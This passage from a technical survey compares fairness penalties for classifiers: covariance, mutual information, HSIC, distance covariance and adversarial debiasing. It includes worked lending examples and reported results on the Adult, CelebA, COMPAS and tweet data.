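The right-hand side contains the difference between the two groups' mean scores. Michele Donini and others proposed using that difference directly in 2018, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor. The penalty takes one pass through the data to compute, and its absolute value is convex for a linear model. It detects only differences in average scores.

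Mutual information looks like a stronger choice, since it is zero only under independence. In practice it depends on what the builder feeds into it. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover works from the mean predicted probability in each group, m_s, and the overall mean, m:

$$\hat D=\sum_s \pi_s\left[m_s\ln\frac{m_s}{m}+(1-m_s)\ln\frac{1-m_s}{1-m}\right]$$

With means of 0.5 and 0.3 this gives 0.021, as in the table. But the formula depends on the model only through those means, so the penalty is zero whenever they are equal, however different the groups' scores are otherwise. The same is true of a chi-squared penalty computed from predicted probabilities. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, add that the prejudice remover handles only one sensitive attribute at a time and has no closed-form solution.

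### How a penalty can vanish while decisions stay unequal

Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a repayment probability of 0.6, but gives half of group B 0.3 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, so the covariance and the prejudice remover's penalty are zero. A lender who accepted each applicant at random with the predicted probability would accept 60% of each group on average, but a lender with a cut-off at 0.5 would accept all of group A and only half of group B.

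Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, studied this failure in relaxations, which are methods that replace the gap with something easier to optimise. They prove that the covariance penalty does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant added to every score. Adding 0.2 to every score raises both group means by 0.2 and does not change their difference, but it can change the acceptance rates substantially. If scores run evenly from −1 to 1 in group A and from −0.2 to 0.2 in group B, the lender accepts half of each group. After the shift, it accepts 60% of A and all of B.

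A flexible model can also reduce the penalty without changing its decisions. Suppose each group has 100 members and group A's mean score is 0.4 higher than group B's. Raising one person's score in B by 40 closes the difference, and if the lender was going to accept that person anyway, no decision changes. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a complex model can adjust a few people's scores in this way with little loss of accuracy, while a simple model has less freedom to do so.

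They tested this on the Adult data, training on 10,000 records with sex as the sensitive attribute but not as an input. Their classifier scores a person by a weighted sum of similarities to as many as 1,000 training examples. The similarity is either linear, which gives a simple model, or Gaussian, which gives a flexible one. They required the relaxed measure to be exactly zero in training and averaged the test results over ten runs:

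| Model | Constraint | Difference in mean scores | Parity gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Linear | Zafar | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian | none | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian | Zafar | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian | Donini | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

For the flexible model, Zafar's constraint removed nearly all of the difference in mean scores but left the parity gap almost unchanged. The linear model reached parity, but its error rate was 0.24, which is what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. Lohaus and colleagues confirm that it was doing roughly that.

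The relaxed measure, the difference in mean scores, can also be a poor indicator of the parity gap for simple models. It was close to useless on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a person is smiling from 38 other labels such as "eyeglasses", again with sex as the sensitive attribute. Zafar's constraint on the linear model cut the difference in mean scores from 0.51 to 0.02 but the parity gap only from 0.25 to 0.21. Lohaus and colleagues' method, which searches for the λ at which the measured gap is zero, cut the gap to 0.02, but the difference in mean scores was still 0.42.

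Part of the failure came from choosing the strength of ordinary regularisation and the kernel width for accuracy alone. When Lohaus and colleagues instead chose the fairest settings whose accuracy was at least 90% of the best, the Zafar and Donini constraints did much better on most of the six datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with the linear model. A builder who uses a covariance penalty should therefore tune the whole model against the real gap. But, as Lohaus and colleagues say, nobody can then tell whether the penalty or the choice of settings made the model fair.

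Theoretical guarantees haven't helped much. Donini and others give a condition under which the relaxed measure is close to the real gap, but the condition is not convex, so they check it only after training, when they could compute the gap directly. Yongkai Wu and others bound the gap from above with a convex function and from below with a concave one, and choose limits on the two so that the real gap must fall in a permitted range. On Lohaus and colleagues' artificial data, no model satisfied both limits for any symmetric range up to ±1.13, and since the gap can't exceed 1, the guarantee covered no useful case on that data.

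### Staying closer to the real gap

The obvious repair is a curve that looks more like a decision. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, count each applicant as

$$\tanh\big(c\,\max(0,f(x))\big)$$

which is 0 for anyone refused and approaches 1 for anyone accepted. On artificial data in two dimensions, it follows the true gap more closely than the linear relaxation does. It is also sensitive to the intercept, and raising one accepted person's score to 40 adds almost nothing.

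The constant c sets how sharp the curve is. An applicant with a score of 0.5 counts as 0.76 of an acceptance when c is 2 and as 0.9999 when c is 10, but the slope at that point, which training uses, falls from 0.84 to 0.002. Padh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend small values of c. For refused applicants the slope is zero whatever c is, so the penalty can only act through people the model currently accepts.

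One can also refuse to approximate. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, penalise the largest difference in acceptance rates over a whole grid of cut-offs b:

$$\max_b\;\Big|P(f(X)>b\mid S=B)-P(f(X)>b)\Big|$$

The comparison is between the protected group and the whole population, so the value at the lender's single cut-off is |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.10. A grid of cut-offs makes sense when users will apply different cut-offs to the same score, or when the score itself is the outcome, as with an insurance premium.

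Minimising this penalty exactly is NP-hard, even with one cut-off and no loss term. Deza and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for each record and cut-off and use mixed-integer optimisation, which uses bounds on the best achievable objective to rule out many combinations of these variables at once. The obvious formulation gives useless bounds because, when the variables may take fractional values, setting all of them to ½ makes every applicant half accepted at every cut-off, so the penalty disappears and the bound is just the loss of ordinary regression. Their main contribution is a tighter formulation, along with a faster approximate method for large datasets. Their approach applies to models that are linear in the features, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

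### Kernels and distances

A third approach compares whole distributions of scores. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, starts from pairs of people. For each pair it takes the similarity of their predictions, M, and the similarity of their sensitive attributes, L, as measured by two functions called kernels. Then it checks whether pairs with similar attributes also tend to have similar predictions:

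$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(MHLH)$$

H subtracts the averages, and the trace Tr sums the products over all pairs. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, note that for some kernels, including Gaussian ones, the population value is zero only if predictions and attributes are independent.

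The value of HSIC depends heavily on the kernels. If similarity is the product of two values (the linear kernel), HSIC is the squared covariance, which is 0.0025 for the lender's table. With Gaussian kernels of width 1 it is 0.0015, and with width 0.5 it is 0.0075. The decisions are the same in all three cases, so a λ that works with one kernel is a poor guide to the λ needed with another. Li and colleagues also warn that HSIC depends on the units of measurement, and propose a normalised version that is less sensitive to the kernel settings.

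Pérez-Suay and colleagues were attracted to HSIC because it can make training very easy. With squared-error loss and a linear model, the best weights have a closed form:

$$\hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\rho I+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}X^\top SS^\top X\Big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here X and S are tables of features and sensitive attributes with each column's average subtracted, y is the list of outcomes, and ρ is the weight of the ordinary regularisation. Changing λ only requires solving the equation again, and S can have several columns. In an artificial example, their kernel method kept the sensitive variable as an input and had about 30% less prediction error than a model trained without it, at the same HSIC.

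The closed form depends on using the linear kernel for the predictions. Li and colleagues explain that the penalty then ensures only that average predictions don't vary with the attribute. In their example, a model predicts the same average income for men and women but a wider spread for one of them, so the top 10% of predicted earners could all be of one sex. Testing for full independence therefore means giving up the closed form.

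Distance covariance does a similar job without a kernel width to choose. With U′ and V′ belonging to a second random person and V″ to a third,

$$\text{dCov}^2(U,V)=E|U-U'||V-V'|+E|U-U'|\,E|V-V'|-2E|U-U'||V-V''|$$

Squared distance covariance is zero only when the prediction and the sensitive attribute are independent. It is 0.01 for the lender's table. It is 0.0375 for the model that gave everyone in A a probability of 0.6 and people in B either 0.3 or 0.9, even though the ordinary covariance for that model was zero.

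Both measures use pairs of records, so computing either one directly on 10,000 records involves about 100 million pairs. They can also be stricter than the task requires. If a model gives everyone in group A a probability of 0.9 and everyone in group B 0.6, a lender with a cut-off at 0.5 accepts them all, so there is no difference in acceptance rates to correct. A penalty on the scores still pushes the two groups' scores together, and may lower accuracy for no benefit.

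### When a rough surrogate still gives the right decisions

The case for the covariance penalty is stronger than the experiments on relaxations suggest. Song and colleagues ask when minimising a smooth objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the original one, which counts classification errors and uses the actual parity gap. A loss and penalty are *Fisher consistent*, a term borrowed from ordinary classification, if the decisions match given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

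Let ℓ₁(t) be the loss when a person who would repay has score t, and ℓ₀(t) the loss for a person who would default. Let g_A(t) and g_B(t) be what a member of each group adds to the penalty. Song and colleagues scale λ so that the best attribute-blind rule accepts when η is above ½ + λ(q − π_A), which makes their λ equal to the earlier one divided by 2π_Aπ_B. For an applicant with repayment probability η and probability q of belonging to A, the slope of the expected objective at t = 0 is

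$$\eta\,\ell_1'(0)+(1-\eta)\,\ell_0'(0)+\lambda\big[q\,g_A'(0)+(1-q)\,g_B'(0)\big]$$

If this slope is negative, the objective is still falling at zero and the best score is positive, so the lender accepts. If it is positive, the lender refuses. The slope therefore has to be negative exactly when the best rule accepts. Song and colleagues prove that, for convex pieces with a strictly convex sum, this happens if and only if

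$$\ell_1'(0)<\ell_0'(0)$$
$$\ell_0'(0)-\ell_1'(0)=g_A'(0)-g_B'(0)$$
$$\tfrac12\big[\ell_1'(0)+\ell_0'(0)\big]+\lambda\big[\pi_A\,g_A'(0)+\pi_B\,g_B'(0)\big]=0$$

These are the conditions for demographic parity with both kinds of mistake weighted equally. The conditions for equal opportunity are similar but have extra terms, because the penalty includes only people whose label is 1.

Logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½ at zero, and the covariance penalty has g_A(t) = π_B t and g_B(t) = −π_A t. The difference between the slopes is 1 for both the loss and the penalty, and both parts of the last equation are zero, so the pair satisfies the conditions. If the builder doubles the penalty, the second condition fails, but this is harmless because the result is the best rule for twice the λ. Forgetting to subtract π_A from s in the covariance formula is worse, because it breaks the last condition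 and raises the threshold by λπ_A in both groups.

So the covariance penalty can lead to the best decisions even though its value is a poor guide to the gap. Lohaus and colleagues' experiments forced the covariance to zero, which need not make the gap zero. Song and colleagues keep the penalty signed and use λ to control how far the covariance moves. A builder who follows them should adjust λ until the measured gap is acceptable and ignore the size of the covariance. However, the theory assumes a model that can represent any function, which no real model can.

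It also assumes that the objective has a minimum. With logistic loss and the covariance penalty, the best score for each applicant is the one that corresponds to a probability of η − λ(q − π_A). If that number is below 0 or above 1, the objective falls without bound. The largest admissible λ is therefore

$$\lambda_{\max}=\min\left\{\inf_{x:\,q(x)>\pi_A}\frac{\eta(x)}{q(x)-\pi_A},\;\;\inf_{x:\,q(x)<\pi_A}\frac{1-\eta(x)}{\pi_A-q(x)}\right\}$$

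In the example with uniform scores and separate thresholds, this limit is 0.4, and parity needs only 0.2 on the same scale. But the most extreme applicants set the limit. With groups of equal size, a single kind of applicant with η = 0.01 and q = 0.9 lowers it to 0.025. Refusing this applicant is right in any case, but the model's weights are shared, so pushing their score ever lower also moves other people's scores.

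In the simulation where the limit λ_max was 1.18, Song and colleagues had to confine the two features to a square, because λ_max would have been zero with unbounded features. Even with a small penalty on the weights, which guarantees that a minimum exists, the real objective stayed near its optimum below the limit and got much worse above it. Exponential loss has no such limit, because it grows faster than any linear penalty in both directions.

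Values of λ don't carry over from one loss to another either. On the consumer credit data, the equal opportunity gap nearly vanished at λ = 0.9 with the support vector machine and at about 0.4 with logistic regression.

### Several attributes at once

Fairness on each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness on their combinations. Suppose four subgroups of equal size have these acceptance rates:

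| | Ethnic majority | Ethnic minority |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 20% |
| Women | 20% | 60% |

Men and women both have an acceptance rate of 40%, and so do the majority and the minority. A penalty on sex plus a penalty on ethnicity is therefore zero, whichever measure the builder uses, even though acceptance rates differ across the four subgroups. Michael Kearns and others named this *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018. The remedy is to treat the combination of sex and ethnicity as one attribute with four values. The chi-squared divergence between decision and subgroup is 0.167, four times its value for the lender's table.

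This works well for a few categories. It doesn't work directly for age in years, and the subgroups soon become small. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use distance covariance instead, because it accepts vectors that mix yes-or-no, categorical and continuous attributes. They consider three ways to build the penalty:

- Adding up the distance covariances for the separate attributes. This misses gerrymandering, so they leave it out of their experiments.
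- *Joint distance covariance*, which measures every dependence among the predictions and all the attributes.
- *Concatenated distance covariance*, which strings the attributes together into one vector and measures its dependence on the predictions. For the four subgroups above, coded as zeros and ones, it is about 0.012.

The joint version counts too much. Age and ethnicity are related in the COMPAS data, and no change to the model can remove that relationship. Some of the resulting terms also involve the predictions, so the penalty can't reach zero and a large λ keeps pushing against something immovable. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on COMPAS with sex, four ethnic categories and age as the sensitive attributes, and averaged ten runs on validation records:

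| Penalty | λ | Squared error | Mutual information | Variance between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% |
| Concatenated | 20 | 0.2193 | 0.032 | 17% |
| Concatenated | 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 9% |
| Joint | 10 | 0.2199 | 0.029 | 13% |
| Joint | 40 | 0.2242 | 0.019 | 8% |
| Joint | 80 | 0.2265 | 0.020 | 7% |

The squared error is between the predicted probability and the outcome. The formula for the next column is the mutual information between prediction and subgroup, with age cut into three bands, although Lee and colleagues call it Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last column is the share of variance in predictions due to differences between subgroup averages.

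Predicting 0.5 for everybody would give a squared error of 0.25, and the concatenated penalty at λ = 80 removed a quarter of the model's advantage over that baseline. Most of the fall in mutual information came at much lower λ, with far less loss of accuracy. Under the joint penalty, mutual information levelled off at about 0.006 from λ = 20 onwards, as the argument about immovable terms predicts, though the damage at high λ was slight. At moderate λ, Lee and colleagues found the joint penalty slightly more accurate than the concatenated one for the same mutual information. When the attributes are related, the concatenated penalty is the safer default.

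Coarse categories cause a similar problem within one attribute. When Lee and colleagues penalised only the difference between white and non-white defendants, that difference shrank, but the differences among non-white groups and between the sexes remained. Units also matter, because if one attribute is age in years and another is sex coded as 0 or 1, age dominates the distances unless the builder rescales it.

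Other methods accept several attributes but do not solve the problem of combinations. Pérez-Suay and colleagues' linear HSIC adds up one squared covariance per attribute, and it is zero for the four subgroups above. Padh and colleagues give each attribute or fairness criterion its own loss. At each step their algorithm searches for a direction that lowers all the losses at once, and it stops when none exists. This avoids choosing a λ for each attribute, but it protects the subgroups only if the builder adds a loss for them.

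### Matching the measure to the task

For equalised odds and equal opportunity, the builder splits the records by true outcome as before and applies the same measures.

| Sensitive attribute | Output | Fairness definition | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Decision at one known cut-off | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Gap computed with a smooth curve close to the yes-or-no decision |
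| Two groups | Decision from a simple model that needs a convex objective | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Signed covariance, with λ set by the measured gap |
| Several categories | Decision or class | Demographic parity or equalised odds | Mutual information or chi-squared divergence |
| Two groups | Score used at many cut-offs | Demographic parity at every cut-off | Largest gap over a grid for linear models, otherwise distance covariance |
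| Any, including several | Numerical prediction | Equal average predictions only | HSIC with a linear kernel on the predictions |
| Continuous, such as age | Score or numerical prediction | Full independence | HSIC with Gaussian kernels, distance covariance or Rényi correlation |
| Several, of mixed types | Score or numerical prediction | Demographic parity for every subgroup | Concatenated distance covariance |

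## Adversarial debiasing

The measures compared so far are formulas computed from the training records. Adversarial debiasing measures dependence with a second model, the adversary, which predicts the sensitive attribute from the first model's output. If these predictions are more accurate than a guess based only on the groups' sizes, the output carries information about the group, and the next update of the first model makes the predictions less accurate.

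Ian Goodfellow and others introduced this kind of training in 2014, using one network to generate realistic images and a second to tell them from real ones. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) applied the idea to particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on unknown experimental conditions. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used it to remove information about a sensitive attribute from a network's hidden layer. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gave the method its usual form, in which the adversary takes the model's output, rather than a hidden layer, as its input.

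### The predictor and the adversary

The first model, called the predictor, has weights θ and an ordinary loss L_P(θ). The adversary has weights u and a loss L_A(θ, u), which is high when the adversary predicts S badly. The adversary receives the predictor's probability rather than its yes-or-no decision, because the decision has no useful gradient.

The fairness criterion determines what the adversary sees:

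| Criterion | Adversary's inputs | Adversary's training records |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ | All |
| Equalised odds | Ŷ and the true label Y | All |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ | Only those with the favourable label |

Under equalised odds, the adversary can predict S to some extent from the label alone, since high earners in the Adult data are mostly men. The predictor can only remove the information about S that Ŷ adds to the label. Beutel and colleagues found that the records used to train the adversary determine in practice which notion of fairness the model ends up with, and that a small number of records is enough for this training.

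### The update rule

At each step, the adversary's weights move down the slope of L_A. The predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

$$g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g-\lambda h,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L_P,\quad h=\nabla_\theta L_A,\quad \mathrm{proj}_h\,g=\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

Zhang and colleagues write α for λ. The first term, g, is ordinary training and lowers the prediction loss. The last term, −λh, raises the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of g that lies along h, so the step towards accuracy does not affect the adversary's loss, at least when the step is small.

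Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 4), h = (2, 0) and λ = 1. Without the middle term, the direction is (1, 4). A small step of size η lowers L_P by 19η, but it also lowers L_A by 2η, which makes the adversary's task easier despite the penalty. With the middle term, the direction is (−2, 4), and the same step size lowers L_P by only 10η but raises L_A by 4η.

The projection also changes what λ does. Without it, the predictor stops where g = λh, the balance between accuracy and dependence set by the penalised objective. With it, the projection cancels all of g at that point and the step λh remains, so the predictor keeps moving. Updates stop only where h and g are both zero. In principle, any positive λ therefore pushes the predictor all the way towards independence, and the size of λ sets the speed. In practice, λ still affects the result because training ends after a limited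 number of steps. A builder who wants to stop part of the way, or to trace a trade-off curve by varying λ, should leave the projection out. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) left it out of *FR-Train* because it made training less stable in their experiments.

### The link to mutual information

Without the projection, the two models solve

$$\min_\theta\max_u\;\big[L_P(\theta)-\lambda L_A(\theta,u)\big]$$

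Let L_A be the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q(S | Ŷ), where q is the probability that the adversary gives to a person's actual group. For a fixed predictor this splits into two parts:

$$L_A=H(S\mid\hat Y)+E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S\mid\hat Y)\,\|\,q(S\mid\hat Y)\big)\big]$$

The first part is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about S that remains once the output is known. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect adversary. Mutual information is I(Ŷ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Ŷ), so with a perfect adversary the predictor minimises

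$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\,I(\hat Y;S)-\lambda H(S)$$

The last term does not depend on θ, so up to a constant this is the general objective with mutual information as the penalty. Louppe and colleagues derived the conditional-entropy form, and Roh and colleagues proved the equality with mutual information for any number of groups. For equalised odds, the same steps give the mutual information between Ŷ and S within each label, averaged over the labels.

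On the lender's acceptance table, a perfect adversary assigns an accepted applicant a probability of 50/80 = 0.625 of being in A and a refused applicant 50/120 = 0.417. Its loss is 0.672, while H(S) is ln 2 = 0.693. The difference is the 0.021 nats of mutual information found earlier. If the adversary guesses the likelier group each time, it is correct for 60% of applicants.

If the adversary is imperfect, the effective penalty H(S) − L_A equals the mutual information minus the Kullback–Leibler term. The penalty can therefore underestimate the dependence in the adversary's training records, but never overestimate it.

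Because the adversary sees each person's score, it can detect differences that group averages hide. The covariance penalty and the prejudice remover both missed such a difference in the earlier example, where everyone in A scores 0.6 and people in B score either 0.3 or 0.9. A perfect adversary can tell everyone's group from these scores, but a logistic regression on the score can't, because the slope of its loss at zero weight is proportional to the difference between the groups' mean scores. That difference is zero, so the regression keeps a weight of zero and guesses at random. Adding the squared score as a second input would let it separate the groups completely. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a linear least-squares adversary can guarantee only that no linear relationship remains.

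### What the guarantees assume

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first concerns the end of training. It assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, that some weights θ₀ give everyone the same output, and that some weights u₀ are the adversary's best choice when the output is useless. It also assumes that both models converge, to θ* and u*. Then

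$$L_A(\theta^*,u_0)\ge L_A(\theta^*,u^*)\ge L_A(\theta_0,u^*)\ge L_A(\theta_0,u_0)=L_A(\theta^*,u_0)$$

The first inequality holds because u* is the adversary's best response to θ*. The second holds because the predictor, having converged, could not raise the adversary's loss by moving towards θ₀. The third holds because u₀ is the best choice against a constant output, and the final equality holds because the output does not affect an adversary with weights u₀. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and access to Ŷ does not lower the adversary's loss.

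The second proposition derives demographic parity from this. If the adversary is perfect and its loss is still H(S), then Ŷ and S are independent, because any dependence would make H(S | Ŷ) smaller than H(S). The third applies the same argument to equalised odds, with H(S | Y) in place of H(S).

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't satisfy the convexity and concavity assumptions. Concavity fails even when the output is linear in θ and the adversary is a logistic regression, because L_A is then convex in θ. The propositions also assume convergence, and Louppe and colleagues note that nobody had proved it for an adversary that takes a limited number of steps between updates of the predictor. The propositions don't guarantee accuracy, since a model with a constant output also satisfies demographic parity.

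### A model that subtracts the group

Zhang and colleagues show the method working on a small artificial example. S is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v is S plus noise, and a feature u is v plus more noise. The label is 1 if v plus a separate noise term is positive. Each noise term is normal with variance 1, and the predictor is a logistic regression on u and S.

Ordinary training produced the score 0.7u + 0.7S. Training with an adversary for demographic parity produced 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6, which gives S a negative weight. The feature u has mean S in each group, and subtracting S leaves a quantity with the same distribution in both. With a cut-off at a probability of ½, the ordinary model accepts 50% of the group with S = 0 and 92% of the group with S = 1, while the adversarially trained model accepts 76% of each.

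This model needs S as an input to subtract it. A logistic regression on u alone could be independent of the group only if the weight on u were zero, and it would then make the same prediction for everyone.

### The Adult experiment

For a test on real data, Zhang and colleagues used the Adult records with sex as the sensitive attribute and equalised odds as the criterion. The predictor was a logistic regression on nearly all the features, including sex. The adversary first sharpened the predicted probability ŷ and then combined it with the label y:

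$$s=\sigma\big((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat y)\big),\qquad \text{score for }S=w_1 s+w_2\,sy+w_3\,s(1-y)+b$$

σ is the logistic function, and c, b and the w's are the adversary's weights. When c is large, s is close to 1 for anyone with a probability above ½ and close to 0 for anyone below, so the adversary can respond to the decision itself. The 1 in front of |c| keeps it from ignoring ŷ altogether, which could be a local minimum that training would struggle to leave.

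This adversary is weaker than the third proposition requires. Once s is near 0, the score is b whatever the label, so everyone with a low prediction gets the same guess. After ordinary training, men make up 82% of the high earners whom the model wrongly predicted to have low incomes, but 59% of the low earners it classified correctly. A perfect adversary would use that difference. Giving y its own weight would fix the problem.

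At first, training got stuck in local minima, and the models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing λ as √t, where t is the number of training steps. To prevent divergence, they shrank the predictor's step size as 1/t, so that the product of λ and the step size still goes to zero.

Accuracy on the 16,281 test records fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The confusion matrices for the two models give these figures:

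| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| High earners predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| All errors | 385 | 576 | 1,891 | 1,949 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of high earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share predicted high | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

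The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in missed high earners from 8.2 points to 1.1. The parity gap fell from 17.2 points to 10.0, but equalised odds leaves part of it in place because a larger share of men than women have high incomes.

The debiased model made 249 more errors than the ordinary one. Of these, 191 were on women, who make up a third of the test records. Women's error rate rose from 7.1% to 10.6%, while men's rose from 17.4% to 17.9%. Nearly all the extra errors on women were predictions of high income for low earners, which would help those women if the prediction decided a loan. Women with high incomes gained almost nothing, since the model correctly identified 327 of them instead of 325. The rates of missed high earners became similar for the two sexes because the men's rate rose, a pattern known as levelling down. In total,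 the debiased model correctly identified 220 fewer high earners than the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equality, because the test set contains only 590 women with high incomes. The 95% margin of error on the gap in the share of high earners the model misses is about 4 percentage points either way. They also compare only one debiased model with one ordinary model, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

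### Divergence and a misleading adversary

Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and wrong settings make it diverge quickly. The clearest sign is that accuracy on the main task drops to chance and stays there. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that accuracy at predicting the sentiment of tweets stayed at 50% when they set λ to 5. According to *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), the penalty may have no visible effect if λ is too small.

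A high adversary loss can mean that the output no longer depends on the group, or that the adversary is out of date. Suppose the adversary has learned that high scores indicate group A. If an update then gives group B the higher scores, the adversary is wrong more than half the time, although the dependence is as strong as before. A builder can detect this by comparing L_A with H(S), or with H(S | Y) under equalised odds. On its own training records, an optimal adversary's loss never exceeds this entropy, because it could simply predict the group shares. A loss well above the entropy means that the adversary needs more updates.

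A loss close to the limit is harder to interpret. It is what independence would produce, but also what a weak adversary would produce.

### Checking with a freshly trained adversary

The standard check is to freeze the finished model and train a new adversary on its outputs. Elazar and Goldberg did this for a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and then predicts either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. They trained the new adversary on this representation and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time for each sensitive attribute.

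During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50%, and stood at 49.0% when they stopped. A new adversary with exactly the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, a new adversary reached 59.7%. Leakage remained in every setting:

| Main task | Attribute | New adversary, ordinary model | New adversary, debiased model |
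|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the advantage over guessing in the first row, but less than a quarter in the last two. Elazar and Goldberg rejected overfitting as an explanation because new adversaries also recovered the attributes from the training tweets.

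A different kind of adversary may recover much more about the sensitive attribute than the one used in training. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested three adversarial methods on the Adult data. With LAFTR, adversaries like those used in training predicted sex with 72% accuracy, and a larger network reached 85%. With MaxEnt-ARL, simple preprocessing of the representation raised accuracy from 50% to 85%. According to *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), such results occur because training removes only the information that the adversary's own class of models can use. In its experiments on Adult and two other datasets, other classes of models could still predict the attribute.

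Balunović and colleagues also give a formula for converting an adversary's accuracy into a limit on unfairness. With two groups of equal size, the best possible adversary has accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest parity gap that any decision rule based on the representation could have. For the lender's decisions, 60% accuracy corresponds to the gap of 0.20. A fresh adversary with 56% accuracy shows that Δ is at least 0.12, but Δ could be larger, since a better adversary might exist. Their own method makes the densities of the two groups' representations computable, which also gives an upper limit on Δ if the input densities are estimated well.

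These failures all concern hidden representations, which have many dimensions where information can remain. An adversary given only a single score has a much easier task, and even a small one can come close to the optimum if it is nonlinear. Louppe and colleagues point out that their theory needs only the one-dimensional output. If a lender will use the model for its own decisions, leakage in the hidden layer does no damage unless it reaches the output, but it matters if somebody else may reuse the representation for a different decision.

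The check should therefore depend on how the lender will use the score. If the lender has a fixed cut-off, it can measure the gaps in its decisions directly, without an adversary. If it will use the score in several ways, it should train new adversaries of several kinds on the scores, at least one of them larger than the original, and test them on records that neither model has seen. For equalised odds, it should compare them with a model that predicts S from the label alone.

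### Making training more stable

The most common remedy for an adversary that lags behind the predictor is to update it more often. Louppe and colleagues allow several adversary steps per predictor step, and in their artificial example they also started from a classifier already trained without the adversary.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary tried to predict sex, tissue type, laboratory platform and source dataset from the hidden layer. Each training step updated the adversary five times, then updated the hidden layer against it twice, and then made one update for age prediction. The learning rates were 0.0003 and 0.0002 for the two adversarial parts and 0.001 for age prediction, because large adversarial steps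 can make training oscillate. The researchers allowed early stopping only after 50 epochs.

Even so, a plain logistic regression trained afterwards recovered considerable information about the attributes. It mostly recovered less as λ rose, but the decline was not steady. Paul and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest error in predicting age, a criterion that ignores how much information leaks. A builder who stops training early should choose the version by measured unfairness as well as accuracy.

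Strengthening the adversary does not reliably help. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, different values of λ, and several adversaries at once. For race in the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries improved on the original. Two adversaries together left more leakage (57.4%) than one, while five reduced it to 54.8%. With ten, Elazar and Goldberg couldn't train the main task. Neither restarting the adversary at intervals nor adding layers to it helped.

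### Replacing the adversary's task

Predicting S is awkward when S combines, say, age in years with several categories. In *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes*, Sohn, Song and Lin (2024) instead give the adversary a score and a sensitive attribute, and it predicts whether the attribute comes from the same person as the score or from someone drawn at random. If scores and attributes are independent, these real and random pairs have the same distribution. With a perfect adversary, the penalty is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, plus a constant. Without the constant, the penalty for the lender's table is 0.011, about half the mutual information, so a λ chosen for one penalty is too strong or too weak for the other. Other methods also avoid predicting S, by using networks to estimate the Rényi correlation between the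 score and the attribute.

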